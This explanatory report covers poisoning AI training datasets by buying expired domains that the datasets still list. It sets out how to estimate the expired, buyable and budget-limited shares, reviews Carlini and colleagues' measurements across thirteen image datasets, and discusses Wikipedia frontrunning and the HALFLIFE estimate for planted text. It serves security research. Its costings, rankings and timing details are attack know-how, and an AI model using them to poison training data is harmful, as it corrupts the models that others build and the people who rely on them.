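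Two registrations had expired, which is 1% of the domains, or 4% of those with a usable date. If all 145 unclear names had also lapsed, the figure would be 77% of the domains. The range is so wide because a record can be missing for two reasons. Some registries don't publish expiry dates, so a name in good standing can be among the 145. A name that has completed the deletion process also has no record, since nobody holds it any more. Any domains that a stranger could register would therefore be among the 145, not the two with an expired date.

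Some of the 44 registrations that look current may also have lapsed. During the registrar's grace period, the registry's record for a .com name already shows the extended expiry date, even if the holder has stopped paying. A past expiry date is therefore a poor sign of whether a name is for sale. Looking up each of the 145 names in the DNS, then checking with a registrar whether those that don't exist can be bought, would have shown which category most of them belonged to.

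## How is the buyable share estimated?

Estimating how much of a dataset a stranger could buy takes the published list of addresses, a DNS lookup for each domain and a registrar's prices for the domains that have lapsed. The images themselves aren't needed. The researcher works through six steps:

1. Reduce every address to its registrable domain.
2. Count the addresses on each domain d. Call this number n_d.
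3. Look up each domain in the DNS and mark it as expired if the answer is NXDOMAIN.
4. Ask a registrar whether it will sell the expired domains.
5. Note the price of each one, c_d.
6. Add up the addresses.

The first step is to cut each hostname down to its registrable domain. Keeping the last two parts of the name works for img.example.com, which becomes example.com, but it would turn img.example.co.uk into co.uk, an ending that nobody can buy. Programmers use the Public Suffix List, a shared catalogue of such endings, to find where the registrable domain begins.

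The count n_d should include every listed address on the domain, even those whose pictures disappeared years before the registration lapsed, because the new holder controls them too.

### The three shares

Let N be the number of addresses in the dataset. Let e_d be 1 if domain d is expired and 0 otherwise, and let b_d be 1 if the domain is expired and a registrar also offers it at an ordinary price. Adding over all domains gives

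expired share = (1/N) Σ n_d e_d

buyable share = (1/N) Σ n_d b_d

Every buyable domain is also expired, so the buyable share can't be larger than the expired share.

The budget-limited share is harder to calculate because the buyer has to choose. With m dollars, they want the set of buyable domains that holds the most addresses and costs no more than m. If x_d is 1 for each domain they buy and 0 for the rest,

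budget-limited share = (1/N) max Σ n_d b_d x_d, subject to Σ c_d x_d ≤ m.

This is called a knapsack problem, after the puzzle of filling a bag with the most valuable items it can carry. Finding the best answer can take a very long time when there are many domains, but a simple rule gets close. The buyer ranks the domains by n_d/c_d, the number of addresses per dollar, and buys from the top until the next domain costs more than the money left.

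This rule gives the exact answer if every domain costs the same. If prices differ, the result falls short of the best possible one by fewer addresses than the first domain the buyer can't afford contains. That hardly matters when the budget covers hundreds of domains. A buyer who wants only certain captions can use the same rule, with n_d as the number of addresses on the domain that have those captions.

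### An invented dataset

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 addresses, which fall into these groups:

| Where the addresses lead | Addresses | List price | Request for the picture | DNS lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working pictures | 8,560 | not for sale | succeeds | resolves |
| Missing files on live sites | 900 | not for sale | fails | resolves |
| Expired domain A | 120 | $12 | fails | NXDOMAIN |
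| Expired domain B | 60 | $10 | fails | NXDOMAIN |
| Expired domain C | 15 | $10 | fails | NXDOMAIN |
| Expired domain D | 5 | $9 | fails | NXDOMAIN |
| A registered name that does not resolve | 40 | not for sale | fails | NXDOMAIN |
| A reseller's domain that shows adverts | 300 | not for sale | returns an advert | resolves |

A program that requests every picture in the dataset finds 1,140 dead links, or 11.4% of the total. Of these, 240 are on domains that return NXDOMAIN, so the expired share is 2.4%. A registrar will sell domains A to D, which account for 200 of the 240 links, so the buyable share is 2.0%. The other 40 links are on a domain that is still registered.

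A buyer with $25 first buys domain A, at ten addresses per dollar, and then domain B, at six. Together they cost $22 and hold 180 addresses, so the budget-limited share is 1.8%. The remaining $3 is not enough to buy another domain. Most of the buyable share is cheap, because domain A alone accounts for 1.2% of the dataset and costs $12. Domains C and D together cost $19 and add only 0.2 percentage points.

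With $31, the buyer would have $9 left after buying A and B. Domain C is next in the ranking but costs $10. Stopping there leaves the buyer with 180 addresses, but skipping C and buying D brings the total to 185. Skipping unaffordable domains is an easy improvement on the basic rule.

All three shares exclude the reseller's domain, although it has more addresses than the four buyable domains combined. The reseller could still change 3% of the dataset by replacing the adverts with any other content.

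### The 2022 measurement

Carlini and colleagues applied this method to ten datasets. They looked up every domain from two data centres in different locations, in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups returned NXDOMAIN. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar explicitly offered it for sale in August and no squatter owned it. They took prices from the registrar Google Domains and ranked the domains by images per dollar.

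The researchers limited themselves to 500 DNS requests a second. At that rate, checking all 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M once takes about three hours, so a full check is practical even for a large dataset. They requested prices only for the top 10,000 domains in each dataset.

Requiring NXDOMAIN in both May and August removes many names that nobody could have bought yet. A lapsed .com name normally spends 35 days outside the DNS before its release, and the two rounds of lookups were at least two months apart, so a name that stayed lapsed throughout would have finished the deletion process. But the requirement also excludes domains that left the DNS in June and were on sale by August.

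That exclusion is one reason the results are lower bounds, so the researchers put a "greater than or equal to" sign before each budget-limited figure. They also exclude domains held by resellers, some of which a patient buyer with more money could get. Another registrar might have charged less than Google Domains. The ranking rule may also fall short of the best possible purchase.

The effect of the 10,000-price limit depends on the budget. At about $10 per domain, $10,000 buys around 1,000 domains, and most of the best bargains are probably among those the researchers priced. But the limit prevents a direct count of everything for sale, because many expired domains have only a few images each. Carlini and colleagues therefore publish the expired share and the budget-limited share for each dataset, but not the buyable share.

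An offer on a registrar's website doesn't guarantee a sale, so the test could also overestimate the buyable share. The researchers bought the 60 domains on which they logged downloads, 30 of them the largest on offer and 30 chosen at random. These purchases are good evidence that the offers were real, but they are too few to give an error rate for a whole dataset.

An earlier version of the paper reports that $10,000 could buy at least 0.11% of CC-3M at August 2022 prices, and a later version reports that $1,000 could buy at least 0.08% at July 2023 prices. Ten times as much money therefore bought less than 50% more of the dataset, although the different price dates make this comparison rough. The invented dataset has the same pattern, since a few domains provide a lot of data for their price and many provide little.

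### Errors in the counts

A researcher who looks up full host names instead of registrable domains will overstate the expired share. Suppose 90 of the 900 missing files in the invented dataset were on image hosts that the sites' owners had retired while keeping their domains. The researcher would then calculate an expired share of 3.3% instead of 2.4%.

The type of lookup matters too. Some domains have no website at their bare name, so a request for the internet address of example.com finds nothing even though img.example.com works. The DNS returns a different answer when a name doesn't exist, but a carelessly written program may treat both answers as failures. It is safer to look up the domain's name servers. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues do this in their daily scans and also request the SOA record, a basic entry that every working domain should have.

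Temporary faults cause less trouble if the program distinguishes between DNS errors, because an overloaded server usually produces a timeout or a server error, not NXDOMAIN. But a domain can return a genuine NXDOMAIN for several weeks if its holder forgets to renew it and later recovers it. A lookup from a second data centre doesn't reveal this, because both get the same answer, but a second lookup months later usually does. The two CC-3M domains that lapsed and returned to their owners are examples.

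Registered names that don't resolve are a more lasting source of error. Zone files are a registry's lists of the names that the DNS can find. According to Verisign's *Top-Level Domain Zone File Data*, the company's zone files omit names awaiting deletion, names without name servers, and names that a registrar or the registry has put on hold. A hold suspends a name without ending its registration.

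In February 2016, .com had about 125 million registered names and just over 124 million in its zone file, so somewhat under 1% of registered names were missing from the DNS. The expired share of a recent image dataset is often around 1% or lower, so mistaking even a small number of registered names for expired ones could distort it. The effect is probably smaller than this comparison suggests, since many names without name servers never had a website and can't appear in an image dataset. Checking with a registrar removes any misclassified names from the buyable share, but not from the expired share.

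Registrars can also disagree about whether a name is available, and Carlini and colleagues count the name as buyable whenever they do. It is unclear how often this happens, but even the records of registered names are inconsistent. *WHOIS Right?* (2024) compared 164 million records for 55 million domains, obtained from registries and registrars through both WHOIS and RDAP, a newer system for looking up registrations. For 7.6% of the domains, the records differed on the registrar, the creation or expiry date, or the name servers. When WHOIS and RDAP differed, RDAP was right 78% of the time. These figures cover details in the records, and availability checks may be more or less reliable.

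PyPI (2025), the main public store of Python software, explains that domains have no official label for having expired. It checks whether the domains behind its users' email addresses have lapsed, because a new holder could receive those users' mail. PyPI infers each domain's state from status information provided by Domainr, a commercial service.

PyPI checks domain status every 30 days so that it will probably notice a lapsed domain while the old holder can still recover it. For .com, this interval fits well with the 35 days of redemption and pending deletion. The same kind of check would improve an estimate for a dataset, because registry status codes distinguish domains in redemption from those anybody can register.

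Prices affect only the budget-limited share, and they change every year. Verisign may raise its wholesale fee for .net names by 10% a year, according to Domain Incite, a trade news site. If every price in the invented dataset rose by 15%, domains A and B would cost $25.30 together, just over the $25 budget. The buyer could afford only A and D, and the share would drop from 1.8% to 1.25%. A dataset with thousands of expired domains is much less sensitive to prices, because the buyer gives up only the purchases that add the least to the share per dollar. A 15% rise would reduce that dataset's share by at most about 13% of its value.

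### What a sample can and cannot tell

To estimate only the expired share, it's enough to check a random sample of addresses. If the true share is p and the sample contains s addresses, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/s).

If the true share is 0.7%, a sample of 10,000 addresses has a margin of error of 0.16 percentage points. The sample would contain about 70 addresses on expired domains, and 95% of such samples would give an estimate between 0.54% and 0.86%. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 points would require about 107,000 addresses, almost regardless of the size of the full dataset.

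The formula works even if a few domains hold most of the addresses, as long as the researcher draws a random sample of addresses, not domains. Most domains hold few addresses, so an estimate from a random sample of domains would swing up or down depending on whether the sample included one of the large ones.

A sample of addresses can't show what a given budget would buy. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that $60 was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M. That is about 41,000 addresses, on perhaps half a dozen domains. A random sample of 10,000 addresses would contain, on average, one address from those domains, and would have a 37% chance of containing none. If one did appear, the sample wouldn't show the domain's size, because an expired host with 7,000 listed pictures and an expired personal site with one picture would both look like a single expired address.

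The complete list of addresses is public, so a researcher can count the addresses on every domain without sampling or sending any requests. The researcher can then check the domains from largest to smallest to find the large expired ones, which determine the start of the budget curve.

A researcher could instead use sampling to estimate the buyable share, which the 2022 study left out. After a full round of DNS lookups, the researcher would draw 1,000 random addresses from those on expired domains and ask a registrar whether their domains are for sale. The proportion for sale would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Multiplying it by an expired share of 0.7% would give the buyable share to within about 0.02 percentage points, with at most 1,000 registrar queries.

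These margins cover only random sampling error. In the invented dataset, the registered name that doesn't resolve is wrongly counted as expired, which adds 0.4 percentage points to the expired share. A larger sample would narrow the margins but wouldn't remove this error.

### Domains that have already changed hands

DNS lookups and registrar offers describe a domain on the day of the check. Finding a domain that lapsed earlier and has a new holder, such as the reseller's in the invented dataset, requires some record of the past. The available methods complement each other:

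| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup | names that don't resolve now | lapsed names that somebody has registered again |
| Registrar's offer | names for sale now, and their price | earlier sales |
| Current WHOIS or RDAP record | a creation date later than the dataset | sales that keep the old creation date, and endings that publish no dates |
| Series of zone files | when a name disappeared from the DNS and when it returned | most country-code names, and changes of holder without a gap |

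The simplest historical test checks whether the registry created a domain's current registration after the dataset's makers collected the picture. If it did, someone must have registered the name again since then. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* describes a similar rule for websites that load scripts from other domains, flagging any of those domains registered after a chosen date. In the invented dataset, the test would flag the reseller's 300 addresses, assuming the reseller registered the name after the registry released it. If the reseller instead won the name at a registrar's auction before deletion, it would keep its old creation date and the test would miss those addresses.

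The rule also needs a collection date, which a list of addresses may not give for each picture. The dataset's release date is an imperfect substitute. Collecting COYO-700M, a list of 747 million captioned images, took nearly a year. If a domain changed hands during that year, after its pictures had been recorded, its new creation date would still be earlier than the release date and the domain would pass the test.

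Zone files can fill in some of a domain's history. Verisign provides them for .com and .net through ICANN's Centralized Zone Data Service. Each file covers an entire top-level domain, so names don't have to be looked up one by one. Saved daily copies show when a name disappeared and when it came back.

For their study of the names under which people publish Java software, Thottungal Valapu and colleagues combined zone files with daily DNS scans and RDAP records. Registries don't publish the full history of a name, so the researchers had to reconstruct it. They had zone files for 1,291 endings, some going back to 2021, and 149 million successful RDAP queries covering 113 million domains. Their algorithm has four stages:

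1. Mark each day on which the domain appeared in a zone file or answered a scan.
2. Treat each unbroken run of marked days as a possible period of registration.
3. Use RDAP to correct these periods. A creation date in the middle of a run splits it in two, and an answer that the name was unregistered keeps the periods on either side apart.
4. Join neighbouring periods if the gap between them is shorter than 80 days and RDAP gives no reason to separate them.

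The researchers then found the domain registration period in which someone published the first package under each Java name, and checked whether that period had ended. For an image dataset, the equivalent is the registration period in which the makers collected the picture. If that period has ended, the domain has probably expired, unless a new period has begun, in which case it has probably passed to somebody else.

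The 80-day threshold makes the method cautious. The cyclist's example.com left the DNS on 13 April and became available on 18 May. If a stranger registered it that day and it returned to the zone file on 19 May, the gap would be only 36 days. Using the zone files alone, the algorithm would treat the name as if the cyclist had held it throughout. Only an RDAP creation date of 18 May would show that it had been registered again. The threshold matches the whole time from expiry to release, but a .com name is missing from the zone for only the last 35 days or so. The researchers acknowledge that they may miss domains caught quickly after release, and prefer this to labelling a name as lapsed when it hasn't.

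Even with this caution, 4,842 Java names (15%) had a domain that had lapsed or changed hands. The researchers could date the end of the earlier registration for 4,053 of these names, and 547 of them had new software published after that date. Someone had registered the domain again for 290 of the 547, but not for the other 257. A DNS lookup on a single day would probably have found most of the 257 and missed most of the 290.

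Image datasets may have different proportions. The 547 names are unusual because people kept publishing under them, and some of the new registrations may belong to former holders who bought their domains back. Still, the result shows that the domains for sale today can be a minority of those that have lapsed since someone first relied on them.

The historical method works least well for country-code endings, because most of their registries don't share zone files. Estonia's .ee has no RDAP server, and Germany's .de leaves registration dates out of its responses. Many records now hide the holder's name for privacy, so a sale that leaves the registration in place can't be detected under any ending. PyPI doesn't try to detect such sales because it assumes both parties agreed to them. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues are seeking the true registration history from a large registry to find out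 how often their reconstruction is right.

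## What shares have been measured?

Carlini and colleagues are apparently the only researchers to have published the share of addresses on expired domains for a range of training datasets. Across thirteen datasets, that share was between 0.09% and 6.48%, and $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.01% and 0.61% of the addresses. The table combines two versions of their paper, which use different budgets. The shares listed for each budget are all lower bounds.

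| Dataset | Released | Addresses (millions) | Expired share | Share for $1,000 (2023 prices) | Share for $10,000 (2022 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 0.48% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 0.79% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 0.23% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 0.15% |
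| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | – |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | – |
| OBELICS | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | – |

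PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face are collections of face pictures, mostly of celebrities, each labeled with the person's name. The datasets from CC-3M to LAION-1B-nolang pair pictures with captions from web pages. The three datasets from 2023 draw on whole web pages, so their rows aren't directly comparable with the others.

LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi and LAION-1B-nolang together make up LAION-5B. Adding them gives about 23.9 million addresses on expired domains, or 0.41% of the whole collection.

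The expired shares of the ten older datasets are identical to the hundredth of a percentage point in both versions of the paper, so they almost certainly come from the DNS lookups of May and August 2022. The $1,000 column, however, uses prices from July 2023. The 2023 datasets didn't exist in 2022, so their figures must come from later lookups.

### Does the share grow with age?

Carlini and colleagues report that older datasets are easier to poison. The face datasets fit this pattern well. Dividing each one's expired share by its age in 2022 gives 0.54 percentage points a year for PubFig, 0.56 for FaceScrub and 0.53 for VGG Face. These are net rates, because a lapsed domain leaves the count as soon as somebody registers it again. The rates are strikingly close, but they come from only three datasets, all with the same kind of content.

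Expired share tracks age less closely in the captioned datasets than in the face datasets. CC-3M was four years old in 2022 and had an expired share of 1.04%, compared with the roughly 2.2% it would have reached at the face datasets' rate. Its larger successor, Conceptual 12M, came out three years later but had a slightly higher share. COYO-700M had the highest share of any captioned dataset, although it was only days old.

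The kind of website on a list seems to matter as much as the list's age. LAION built the three parts of LAION-5B with the same method and released them in the same year, so age can't explain why the expired share was 0.55% for captions in languages other than English and 0.29% for English ones. The two parts may draw on different kinds of sites, or on country-code domains that owners renew at different rates, but the totals don't show which.

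Age is an even weaker guide to the share a fixed budget buys, because that share also depends on dataset size. At an assumed price of $10 per domain, $1,000 buys about 100 domains whether the list has 60,000 addresses or two billion. In PubFig, 0.32% is only about 190 pictures, while 0.01% of LAION-2B-en is about 232,000. The three oldest datasets are also the three smallest, so their high percentages partly reflect their size. FaceScrub also breaks the age pattern here, since its $1,000 share is almost twice that of PubFig, which is four years older.

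### COYO-700M on its release day

Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper when COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, so they could test a large dataset while it was new. They found that 0.1% of its images, about 747,000, were already on expired domains. A buyer could have controlled those images by purchasing the domains for less than $1,000 in total.

Domains can start to lapse as soon as a dataset's makers begin recording addresses. In this case the makers needed nearly a year to gather the images, so some domains had lapsed before the list was public. A .com name takes up to 80 days to go from expiry to open sale, so any domain whose registration ended in roughly the first nine months of the collection could have been available on release day.

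COYO's expired share of 1.51% may be slightly too high relative to the other datasets. The researchers' protocol called for lookups in both May and August, but COYO's list wasn't public in May, so its figure probably comes from the August lookups alone. Those would also count domains that had lapsed for only a few weeks. This is unlikely to explain much of the 1.51%, because the 2023 datasets had no lookups in May 2022 either, and none of their shares exceeds 0.24%.

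### What a given sum buys

Carlini and colleagues write that a buyer could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. At $10 per domain, $60 would cover six domains, which the buyer would have to renew every year.

The number of pictures in a 0.01% share depends on the size of the dataset. In PubFig it is six pictures, which might all be on one domain, and in LAION-400M it is about 41,000. To make up 0.01% of LAION-2B-en, six domains would need to hold about 39,000 listed pictures each.

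The caption under the paper's cost curve makes a weaker claim, that 0.01% of a dataset "often" costs $60 or less. That wording fits the later table better, because even $1,000 buys only about 0.01% of MMC4-FF or OBELICS, which weren't in the first version.

In LAION-400M, the expired domains that offer the most images per dollar run out quickly. About 2.9 million images, or 0.71% of the dataset, are on expired domains. Of these, $1,000 would buy about 204,000, or 0.05% of the dataset. Spread over 100 domains, that is about 2,000 images each, roughly 28 times the dataset's average of 73 per domain (408 million images on 5.6 million domains).

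The larger budget in the first version can be used to estimate what the next 900 domains would add. The table below assumes every domain costs $10. Its last column subtracts the $1,000 share from the $10,000 share. This is only a rough guide because the prices are a year apart and the published percentages are rounded.

| Dataset | Addresses per domain, first $1,000 | Addresses per domain, next $9,000 |
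|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 7,500 | 415 |
| LAION-400M | 2,000 | 45 |
| Conceptual 12M | 144 | 4 |
| CC-3M | 26 | 1.1 |
| VGG Face | 44 | 1.7 |
| FaceScrub | 6.5 | 0.2 |
| PubFig | 1.9 | 0.1 |

In every row, the first hundred domains supply far more addresses per domain than the next nine hundred. Across the ten datasets, ten times the money typically bought only 20% to 50% more addresses. The share for LAION-2B-en appears to double, from 0.01% to 0.02%, but rounding could account for much of the increase.

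A buyer who spent $10,000 on expired domains in LAION-400M would still lack about 2.65 million of the images on such domains. If the remaining domains held 45 images each, buying the rest would take another 59,000 domains and cost $590,000. The true cost would probably be higher, because domains further down the ranking hold fewer images. The estimate also assumes that every expired domain is for sale.

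### How much of the expired share was for sale?

Results for the two smallest datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, suggest that most of the $10,000 went unspent. Every domain on a list has at least one address, so 1,000 domains from PubFig would hold at least 1,000 addresses, but the $10,000 share of 0.48% is only about 280. The buyer must have run out of domains at ordinary prices long before running out of money. Similarly, $10,000 buys about 840 addresses from FaceScrub, and the last $9,000 adds hardly any.

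For these two datasets, the $10,000 share should therefore be close to the buyable share, which Carlini and colleagues don't report. The $10,000 share is about one fourteenth of the expired share in PubFig and between a sixth and a fifth of it in FaceScrub.

Several things could explain such a large gap. Squatters may have owned some of the domains, and others may have been registered names that don't resolve. The price check may also have contributed, because it covered only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset. If that limit applied to all domains, not just expired ones, it could have left out some sites with a single picture.

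The expired share of a dataset can be much larger than the share a stranger could buy. PubFig has the highest expired share in the results, at 6.48%, but a buyer could have obtained less than half a percent of the dataset. The gap may be different for the large web datasets, whose lists contain many more small sites.

Carlini and colleagues also report how many downloads failed in these two datasets, so the dead share, the expired share and an approximate buyable share can be compared:

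| Dataset | Download failed | Expired share | Share for $10,000 | Expired, as part of failures | Bought for $10,000, as part of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 54.7% | 6.48% | 0.48% | 12% | 0.9% |
| FaceScrub | 44.5% | 4.51% | 0.79% | 10% | 1.8% |

Another 10.2% of PubFig's addresses and 7.0% of FaceScrub's returned something that wasn't a valid image. Counting those as lost too would slightly lower the figures in the last two columns.

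Expired domains accounted for about one in twelve missing images in CC-3M, one in eight in PubFig and one in ten in FaceScrub. These shares are similar even though PubFig and FaceScrub are much older and have lost far more of their images, so expired domains seem to have accumulated roughly in proportion to dead links. However, $10,000 would have bought the domains behind only 1–2% of the dead links.

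### Two versions of the same results

The results quoted from this paper depend on the version. Carlini and colleagues first released it as a preprint in 2023, with ten datasets, a budget of $10,000 and prices from August 2022. The later version has thirteen datasets, a budget of $1,000 and prices from July 2023. Carlini and colleagues presented the work at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

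| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets in the table | 10 | 13 |
| Budget | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Date of prices | August 2022 | July 2023 |
| Lowest and highest budget-limited share | 0.02% and 0.79% | 0.01% and 0.61% |
| COYO-700M on release day | 0.15% for under $10,000 | 0.1% for under $1,000 |

The researchers didn't update every sentence to match. The later text still gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for what a modest budget could buy, while the table beside it runs from 0.01% to 0.61%. The old range exactly matches the first version's table, so it is evidently left over from the $10,000 budget. Combining it with the new budget would overstate what $1,000 buys. The abstract also still refers to ten datasets.

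Both versions of the paper date the release-day result for COYO to 30 August 2022, but each figure equals COYO's entry in that version's table, and the later table uses prices from July 2023. The later figure probably combines the August 2022 list with newer prices. This hardly affects the conclusion, since even the original calculation found more than a million images available on the first day to a buyer with $10,000.

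The later version is more useful for judging the risk because it shows that a buyer can get most of the same addresses with a tenth of the original budget.

### What has happened since 2023?

No independent team appears to have repeated the measurement on these datasets or newer ones. The closest attempt is an informal OffSecML Wiki entry from October 2023, *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets*, which looks at expired domains in Conceptual Captions but gives no share comparable with those in the table.

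More recent papers usually report how many addresses still work, without checking whether the dead ones are on expired domains. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports 1.12 billion valid addresses out of the 1.39 billion in DataComp-1B, a selection from CommonPool. This implies a loss of about 19%, but the list also contains 147.7 million duplicates. If the valid count already excludes these, the loss is closer to 10%. The best recent upper limit on the expired share comes from the April 2025 CommonPool sample, where errors that could indicate an expired domain affected at most about 4% of addresses.

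The expired shares of the older datasets have probably risen. Between 2022 and 2026, LAION-400M's expired share would have risen by about one percentage point at CC-3M's average rate, or by just over two at the face datasets' rate, to between roughly 1.7% and 3%. This estimate extrapolates from four small lists. Re-registration is unlikely to have offset the increase, because new holders registered only about a fifth of lapsed .com names within 300 days.

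The share that $1,000 can buy is harder to predict because it depends mainly on the largest hundred or so domains for sale. A few purchases by resellers could lower it noticeably, and it could just as easily rise if a large photo host's domain expired. Higher registration prices would lower it only slightly.

The researchers bought some of the largest domains themselves, which took them off the market. A notice on these domains said the researchers would let them expire after the study, so some of the domains most worth buying in 2022 may have become available again.

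Resale lowers the measured share of domains available to buy, but it doesn't make the addresses trustworthy. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* describes Sable Squirrel, a group that buys old domains for football streaming and gambling. Infoblox confirmed that 405 of the group's domains, about 4% of the total, also controlled malware. The group had originally used its domains for other purposes, and the malware use began in a single wave in late 2025. A domain that serves harmless adverts today could also return something else during a later download. A new measurement should therefore count domains that have changed hands as well as those still unregistered, as the study of Java software did.

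LAION took down the original LAION-5B in December 2023 and replaced it with Re-LAION-5B in August 2024, according to Hong and colleagues. The LAION-5B rows in the 2022 results therefore describe lists that LAION no longer distributes. But people still hold copies, and much of the content is also in other datasets. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, so a buyer who registers one domain may gain control of addresses in both.

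Subsets of LAION's data also remain in use. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* accompanies a 2026 release of new captions for about 490 million images. Roughly 106 million of the images come from two existing LAION subsets of visually appealing or high-resolution pictures, and 11.5 million come from Conceptual 12M. A subset's expired share can be quite different from the full list's, because the selection may favour large photo sites or small personal ones. Nobody has published a separate expired share for either LAION subset.

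## Are text corpora exposed in the same way?

Buying an expired domain can't change text that a published corpus already contains, and most public corpora for training language models are snapshot datasets. C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3 take all or nearly all of their text from pages that Common Crawl saved. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts Common Crawl's share at 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and 100% for DCLM and FineWeb. A buyer can still change what the next crawl finds, and some text corpora also list images that users have to download themselves.

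If a stranger takes over the cyclist's example.com, the stranger's text can therefore enter only a later corpus, and only if a crawler saves the new page and the makers of that corpus keep it.

A saved copy is only as trustworthy as the page was when it was crawled. Carlini and colleagues show this with Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order, so a vandal can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. A bad edit made just before then stays in the published copy even if a volunteer soon reverts it on the site. The researchers didn't edit any articles, but they estimated that this method, which they call frontrunning poisoning, could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in one copy, ignoring obstacles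 such as blocked accounts. Someone who re-registers an expired domain doesn't need to time their changes this way, because no volunteer will revert them before the crawl.

### Pictures listed in text corpora

OBELICS and Multimodal C4 contain web pages with pictures in their original positions in the text. Both datasets store the text itself but only the addresses of the pictures, so each user has to download the pictures again. Someone who buys an expired domain could therefore replace the pictures it hosted, but not the surrounding text.

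The 2022–2023 measurements for OBELICS and Multimodal C4 count pictures rather than pages. OBELICS has 353 million pictures on about 141 million pages, and Carlini and colleagues list its size as 353 million. Its expired share of 0.09% is therefore about 318,000 pictures. For the version of Multimodal C4 in the study, the expired share of 0.14% is about 525,000 pictures.

The entry for Falcon RefinedWeb is harder to interpret, because RefinedWeb is mainly a text corpus, built to train the Falcon language models. Carlini and colleagues describe only the ten older datasets in their text. The RefinedWeb entry almost certainly counts pictures too, because the study's method counts images on expired domains, and RefinedWeb's public release lists the address and alt-text of pictures next to each page's saved text. The release also has nearly a billion pages, far more than the 276 million items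 in the study. The expired share of 0.24% therefore doesn't mean that a buyer could rewrite 0.24% of RefinedWeb's text. Someone who trains a model on the text alone never requests the picture addresses, so replacing the pictures doesn't affect them.

### Text that somebody downloads again

Some text datasets are also distributed as lists of URLs, such as RefinedGAW, which covers German academic websites. Anyone who takes over an expired domain on such a list could replace a document's whole text. Anyone who refetches the pages in a snapshot corpus to get newer versions faces the same risk. Nobody seems to have published the share of URLs in such a text dataset that point to expired domains.

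Far more text reaches language models through new crawls, such as Common Crawl's monthly ones. The autumn 2022 crawl covered 3.15 billion pages on 34 million registered domains, including 1.3 billion pages at addresses no earlier crawl had visited. New pages evidently get in easily, though pages from earlier crawls can drop out.

In an appendix to the first version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues argue that someone who buys an expired domain from an earlier crawl can expect Common Crawl to revisit it and save the new content. The buyer could also add links to more pages, which the crawler would discover. Nobody moderates these pages, so they could enter every crawl for as long as the buyer keeps the domain.

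The researchers' own observations give less reason to expect a crawler to visit an expired domain that someone has bought. Common Crawl appears to lower the priority of domains that fail to return a working page in several crawls in a row. More than 90% of the responses it recorded from expired domains the researchers had bought came from a single domain. Others had relatively little crawler traffic over three years. But the researchers answered requests with "not found" errors, which may have kept the priority low. Their results therefore can't show how soon a crawler would return to a domain that had started serving ordinary pages again.

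Some loss of priority seems hard to avoid for .com names that go through deletion. They are out of the DNS for 35 days or more, so a monthly crawler will probably fail to reach them at least once. A name that a registrar auctions before deletion may never become unreachable.

### The HALFLIFE estimate

Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how likely planted text is to end up in a training corpus. They applied it to public comment sections, where a stranger can add text to a page that belongs to someone else. The estimate is a product of three probabilities:

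P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first is the chance that a stranger can put text on the page. The second is the chance that the text remains after a program extracts the readable text from the saved page. The third is the chance that the page then passes the filters corpus makers use to remove unwanted material.

For the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them. To measure the second without posting on real websites, they replaced the comments in the saved copies with questions and answers averaging about 38 words. They then ran the extraction program used for Dolma 3 and DCLM, which strips out menus and other material around the main text. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

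The third factor comes from Dolma 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. A test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a program that scores quality kept 47.1% of what remained, which makes 5.5% overall. The full product is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%, about one page in 750. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

A route is closed if any one factor is near zero. Graf and colleagues also examined automated advertising, which lets anyone with money place content on other people's pages. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the saved pages. Nearly all the slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running their code.

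The 3.4% may be too high, since a visible comment section doesn't prove that a stranger can post there. In a separate count by type of comment software, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages (23%) accepted comments without an account. Websites may also block automated posting in ways that don't appear in a saved page.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and assumes that somebody posts on every page that allows it, while the second is a share of a finished corpus. Most crawled pages never reach the corpus, so the same number of planted pages would make up a larger share of it.

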